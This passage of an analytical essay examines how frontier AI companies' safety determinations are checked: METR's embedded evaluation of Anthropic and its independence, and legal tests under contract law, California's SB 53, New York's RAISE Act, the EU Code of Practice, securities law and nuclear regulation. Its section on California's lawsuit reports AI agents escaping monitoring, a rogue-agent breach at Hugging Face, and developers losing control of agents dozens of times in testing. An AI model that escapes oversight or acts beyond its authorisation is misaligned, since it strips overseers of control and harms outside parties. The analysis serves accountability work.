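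| What could Anthropic redact? | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Only information in narrow categories set in advance |

The categories include customer data, communications with lawyers and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the contents. Fixed categories should make it harder for Anthropic to remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing. But they may not prevent another heavily redacted assessment, since Anthropic also regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. How much METR can publish will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories.

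Evaluators who work inside a company could detect breaches that are very hard to see from outside, such as a release that went against the officers' recorded conclusion. In September, Amodei wrote that such evaluators should verify whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. They could still overlook the same problems as the company's staff, and might have missed the gap in Anthropic's filters on contractors' traffic, as its staff did.

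EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic currently uses embedded evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei wants legislation to require them at frontier companies.

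OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also let METR examine their models or practices. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an evaluation and risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that METR completed before the model's release. This timing is better than what Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports provide, because OpenAI could have considered the findings before deciding whether to deploy. METR also investigated the Hugging Face breach in August 2026. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that investigation could interpret the evidence about as well as she could, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

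Google joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in an early 2026 pilot on the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting without authorisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That made the pilot much more transparent than the autumn assessment of Anthropic. But companies could also leave the pilot silently, so the public might not have learned that one had withdrawn. Google DeepMind decides for itself when to involve outsiders unless a law requires it, so METR's access depended on the company's willingness to take part.

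Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an evaluator leaves open what the evaluator will see and whether it can publish an unfavorable result.

### How independent METR is

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on foundations and other donors, and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. But AI companies do give it large numbers of free tokens (units of model usage that customers normally pay for), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

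*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that these tokens compromise METR's independence because they are the companies' main product and may be worth millions of dollars. METR cannot pay salaries with tokens, so they are less tempting than cash. They still give the companies some leverage, because an organisation that studies AI models would struggle to do its research if it suddenly had to pay for all its usage.

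Gyges also traces a financial connection between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. As Open Philanthropy, it supported the organisation from which METR later separated. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly ended this connection, but notes that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this is unproven.

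The personal ties are easier to establish, because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, partly because they cover past relationships and shared homes. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who currently have such a relationship with someone at the company, but not former partners, close friends or people who share an office building.

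The small size of outside review groups also limits what they can check. METR has about 35 employees, according to a figure Gyges cites, while Anthropic has thousands. Six embedded evaluators can investigate a few important questions well, but they cannot watch everything that might go wrong.

More seriously, METR needs a company's permission to do this work. Anthropic can end the embedding, and METR has acknowledged that its assessments depend on good working relationships with the companies. An evaluator that expects to return next year has a reason to soften its criticism. The experiment with professional auditors suggests that this could happen without anyone intending it.

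METR's record is fairly good evidence that the pressure has not silenced it. In May 2026 METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and Anthropic then gave METR more access. In November METR published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold, although Anthropic had told the public that they had not.

However, in all three reviews whose conclusions appear here, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low or very low. Its criticisms embarrassed the company but did not give anyone a strong reason to stop a release. The relationship would be under much more strain if METR found the risk unacceptable when Anthropic had a valuable model ready to launch. Anthropic could ignore the finding or choose a different reviewer for its next report. The trust would have to approve the replacement for a review under Anthropic's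 policy, but neither METR nor the trust could use the review process to block the launch.

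## What the law asks of a company's own determination

An outside reviewer such as METR can only publish its disagreement with a company, but a court or regulator can order the company to pay or to stop. When a rule depends on what the company concluded, a judge has to decide what to test: whether the officers believed the conclusion, whether a careful person with the same information would have reached it, whether the company recorded adequate reasons at the time, or whether the conclusion was correct.

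Suppose a company finds that a model is below a threshold and releases it, but the finding turns out to be wrong. The table shows how the company would fare under each kind of test.

| What happened inside the company | Honesty | Reasonableness | Documentation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officers did not believe the finding | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| They believed it but ignored plain evidence | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
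| They weighed the evidence well but kept no record | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| They weighed the evidence well and recorded their reasons | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A documentation requirement is stricter here than a reasonableness requirement because the company must both have good reasons and record them. Only a correctness requirement holds a company responsible for a wrong determination that it reached carefully and documented well.

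### Promises that depend on being satisfied

Contract law dealt with promises that depend on a party's own judgment long before AI. In the California Supreme Court's *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a property developer planning a shopping centre had agreed to buy the land next door. He had 120 days to complete the purchase, which was subject to his agents "obtaining leases satisfactory to the purchaser". The owner, Amelia Hopper, backed out before the deadline. The trial court ruled for her, holding that the contract was "illusory" because a buyer who could escape by calling any lease unsatisfactory had promised nothing.

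Critics of safety frameworks make much the same argument about judgment-based clauses. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument in this case and reversed the judgment, because the buyer had a duty to judge the leases in good faith. His dissatisfaction had to be genuine and had to concern the leases, so he could not have rejected good leases out of regret over the price of the land.

If the condition in such a clause concerns commercial value, operative fitness or mechanical usefulness, courts ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or judgment, they ask only whether the person deciding was honest. The court treated the leases as a matter of judgment because assessing one meant weighing its length, rent, restrictions and renewal options, as well as the tenant's finances and type of business. Under section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts,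 an influential 1981 summary of American contract law, courts should prefer the reasonable-person standard whenever they can practicably determine whether a reasonable person would be satisfied.

By this reasoning, courts would often apply the stricter standard to a capability threshold. Whether a model can build working attacks on a browser, for example, is close to a question of operative fitness, and other experts can check it. But judging whether a model's risks are "justified by corresponding benefits", as Anthropic's policy puts it, involves even more factors than judging a lease, so a court would probably ask only whether the officers honestly believed the risks were justified.

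A contract's wording can weaken even the requirement that a party decide honestly. In *Steiner v. Thexton* (2010), the buyer had "absolute and sole discretion" to call off the purchase, and the California Supreme Court treated the agreement as an option, which leaves its holder free to buy or not. An "if we determine that X" clause commits a company to more, because the company must act once it determines that X.

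A safety framework usually isn't a contract, however, so the duty has to come from legislation. Because the public gives the company nothing in exchange for its promises, a member of the public cannot sue when the company breaks one.

### California's duty to follow the framework

California created such a duty in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews their adequacy before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how the company decides whether it has modified a model enough to need a new public report. SB 53 does not set these standards itself.

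A court can test a company's determination only as strictly as the wording of the company's framework allows. If a clause depends on a fact, the company violates SB 53 when it gets the fact wrong, because the duty to comply has no exception for honest mistakes. If the clause depends on what the company determines, a company that is sincerely mistaken still complies. A court might borrow the good-faith requirement from contract law and refuse to count an insincere determination, but SB 53 does not state such a requirement for this duty.

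SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to replace fixed rules with judgments. A company that finished its evaluations three days after a fixed deadline, as Anthropic did in 2024, would now be breaking state law, while one that wrongly but sincerely cleared a dangerous model under an "if we determine" clause would have followed its framework. The penalty reduces that incentive a little because it depends on the violation's severity. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, it can't exceed $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

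SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and bars large developers from making them about whether they have followed their frameworks. The company's wording gives it less protection under these bans. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, so its determination becomes a public statement that a court can test.

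The ban does not apply to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A sincere but careless assurance of safety could therefore break the law even if it complied with the framework. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exception among several amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

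Two of Anthropic's findings from February 2026 show how the ban might work. The company later corrected its "very low" rating on known biological and chemical weapons to "low". A court would have to decide whether the difference was material, and then whether a reasonable developer would have checked that its filters were running on its contractors' platforms. On automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence in the company's report was inadequate. Poor evidence would not make a true conclusion false, but the statement could still mislead if it implied that the company had better evidence than it did.

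SB 53's good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not its duty to comply. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, if a court accepted the critics' reading of OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards, OpenAI could have broken the law even if it misread its own framework honestly. Its public assurance that it had complied might still be lawful if the misreading was reasonable. Fortune wrote that the case could become the first test of the law and cost OpenAI millions of dollars, but no court has ruled on it.

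OpenAI described its reading as a clarification, which could also matter because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI was narrowing the clause instead of explaining it, a statement in a system card may not have met that requirement.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July breach at Hugging Face, but it relied mainly on older laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered the breach, a gap that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called a mistake. The Assembly's analysis suggests one reason. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but lawmakers had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The duty to follow a framework has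 no such limit, so a company could violate it without hurting anyone.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, and seeks money and an order to stop the risky activities.

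The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but much of the state's case does not depend on any determination under a framework. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. Whether monitoring was running is a question of fact. The state also argues that the attack was foreseeable, and foreseeability is a test of reasonableness that OpenAI cannot weaken through its own wording.

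OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company takes misalignment seriously. This reply may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was normal for the industry, but it doesn't address whether the company's assurances were accurate. The court has not yet tested either side's account.

The investigation also shows how hard it can be for a regulator to get evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says it received mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full text for five years, but this helps a regulator only if it can obtain that text.

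### New York's reporting deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the earlier text with one much closer to California's law. Both laws require companies to comply with their own frameworks and prohibit them from making false statements, and both make the same exception for good faith and reasonableness.

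The earlier text of New York's RAISE Act would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, regardless of what the developer's framework allowed. The final version drops this ban. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

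New York's incident-reporting rule deals better with a company that is slow to reach a conclusion. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If staff see clear evidence of an incident on Monday morning, the report is due by Thursday morning, even if the officers don't make a formal determination until two weeks later. By contrast, Anthropic's 30-day period for analysing a riskier internal model starts only when the company makes its own determination.

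The same approach would work for capability thresholds, but the RAISE Act does not apply it to them. The act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The act also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and safeguards, while California requires only a description of their approach. The office might use the words "in detail" to demand more precise criteria, but it cannot enforce the act before January.

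### The EU's written justification

The EU requires companies to explain the determination itself more fully. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company must set criteria for accepting each severe risk. These are normally measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must justify the criteria, apply them, and go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The central clause still depends on the company's own judgment, because the company chooses the criteria and decides whether the model meets them.

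The Code limits the company's judgment by requiring a safety margin for what the company may have got wrong. The margin must allow for tests that failed to show a model's full abilities, for abilities that improve after the assessment, and for safeguards that people bypass or switch off. Such a margin could have allowed for Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic before anyone knew about it. But the Code does not specify how large the margin must be, so a company could choose one too small to change any decision.

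The company must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company that weighed the evidence well but did not document its reasoning would not meet this requirement.

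Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It could therefore find that even a carefully documented determination was wrong, but it can fine the company only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for each violation in California.

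No published decision yet shows how far the Commission will defer to a company's own criteria. If it accepts almost any criteria that a company has justified at length, the Code will improve companies' documentation without making releases much safer.

### Beliefs in a share prospectus

American securities law applies whenever a determination appears in a prospectus, as Anthropic's finding on automated research did in November 2026. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of newly issued shares sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

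In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere statement of belief is not an untrue statement of fact merely because the belief turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

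A company can still be liable if it did not hold the belief, if it supported the belief with an untrue fact, or if it left out facts about how it formed the belief whose omission would mislead a reasonable investor. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful could mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. But it need not disclose every doubt. The court gave the example of one junior lawyer who disagrees with six senior colleagues.

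Anthropic's disclosure that it had "made a determination" contains several claims that a court would treat differently from one another. The claim that its officers made the determination is one of fact, which meeting minutes could prove. Their conclusion about whether the threshold had been met is an opinion, so investors could not win merely by showing that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2. Anthropic also gave its reasons, including what it expected from future models. If it did not hold those expectations, it would have supported its opinion with a false statement of fact. Congress protects many forward-looking statements by public companies from private lawsuits, but it excluded initial public offerings from that protection.

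A finding that a threshold had *not* been met would be more likely to lead to a lawsuit, because investors usually sue over bad news that a company left out. If a company said in its prospectus only that it believed it was below the threshold, but had described exceeding it as plausible in its private analysis, investors could argue that they took the statement to mean there was a comfortable margin. The company could answer that most of its experts agreed with it, as in the example of the six senior lawyers. Which argument succeeded would depend on the rest of the prospectus, including any warning that the finding was uncertain.

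Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it read when it took effect, so a company can correct an earlier draft before it sells any shares. Anthropic's shares began trading after it had disclosed its determination, so buyers would have to base a claim on the corrected version.

A company can satisfy *Omnicare* by being open about weak evidence. If Anthropic had written in a prospectus that it believed Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated research, and that this belief rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, investors could have judged the evidence for themselves. The law would not have required a better survey. Section 11 also compensates only investors, and only for losses on their shares, so someone harmed by a model that a company had wrongly cleared would have no claim under it.

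The table sorts these laws by what they test and by what happens to a company that is wrong despite being honest and careful.

| Rule | What a court or regulator can test | Result of an honest, careful mistake | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law on satisfaction clauses | Reasonableness where practicable, otherwise honesty | No breach | The other party |
| SB 53 and RAISE, duty to follow the framework | Whatever the framework's wording makes decisive | A breach only if the clause depends on a fact | State attorney general |
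| SB 53 and RAISE, false statements | Honesty and reasonableness | No violation | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Reasonableness and documentation, with power to test the model | Possible order to act, but no fine | European Commission |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Honesty, supporting facts and misleading omissions | No liability for the belief itself | Buyers of the shares |

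### How nuclear plants judge a "minimal" increase in risk

American nuclear plant operators make a similar determination themselves, but the regulator can check whether it was right. Every plant has a safety analysis report, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews when it licenses the plant and the operator then keeps up to date. Under the rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change the plant without a licence amendment if the change meets eight criteria. Among other things, the change must not cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident already analysed, the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. It also must not create the possibility of a new type of accident.

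"Minimal" is as vague as Anthropic's "significantly more capable", but NRC-endorsed guidance makes it more precise. A change can count as minimal if it raises the frequency of an accident by up to 10%, or if it no more than doubles the likelihood of a malfunction. For the radiation dose from an accident, a change may use up at most 10% of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. Ten changes that each used the full 10% would leave 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original gap, so small steps can bring a plant closer to the limit but never past it. If an AI company compares each model only with the one before, small increases in risk could add up past any such limit.

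Another criterion restricts how the operator reaches its conclusion. The operator generally needs the NRC's approval before making a change that departs from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis report. An AI company under a similar rule could not have replaced its saturated tests with a staff survey and used the survey to clear its own model.

The rule lets operators make thousands of minor changes without waiting for permission. For each change, the operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why it did not need an amendment. The operator must also send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Inspectors review a sample of the evaluations and can cite the operator for a violation if a change did need approval, even if the operator believed it didn't.

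The rule works less well when inspectors miss a bad evaluation. Southern California Edison relied on it when replacing the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after unexpected wear, and the company permanently closed the plant the next year. The NRC's inspector general found in 2014 that inspectors had looked at Edison's evaluation in 2009 and missed an opportunity to identify its weaknesses. Because Edison had to write down its reasons, the inspector general could still examine them five years later.
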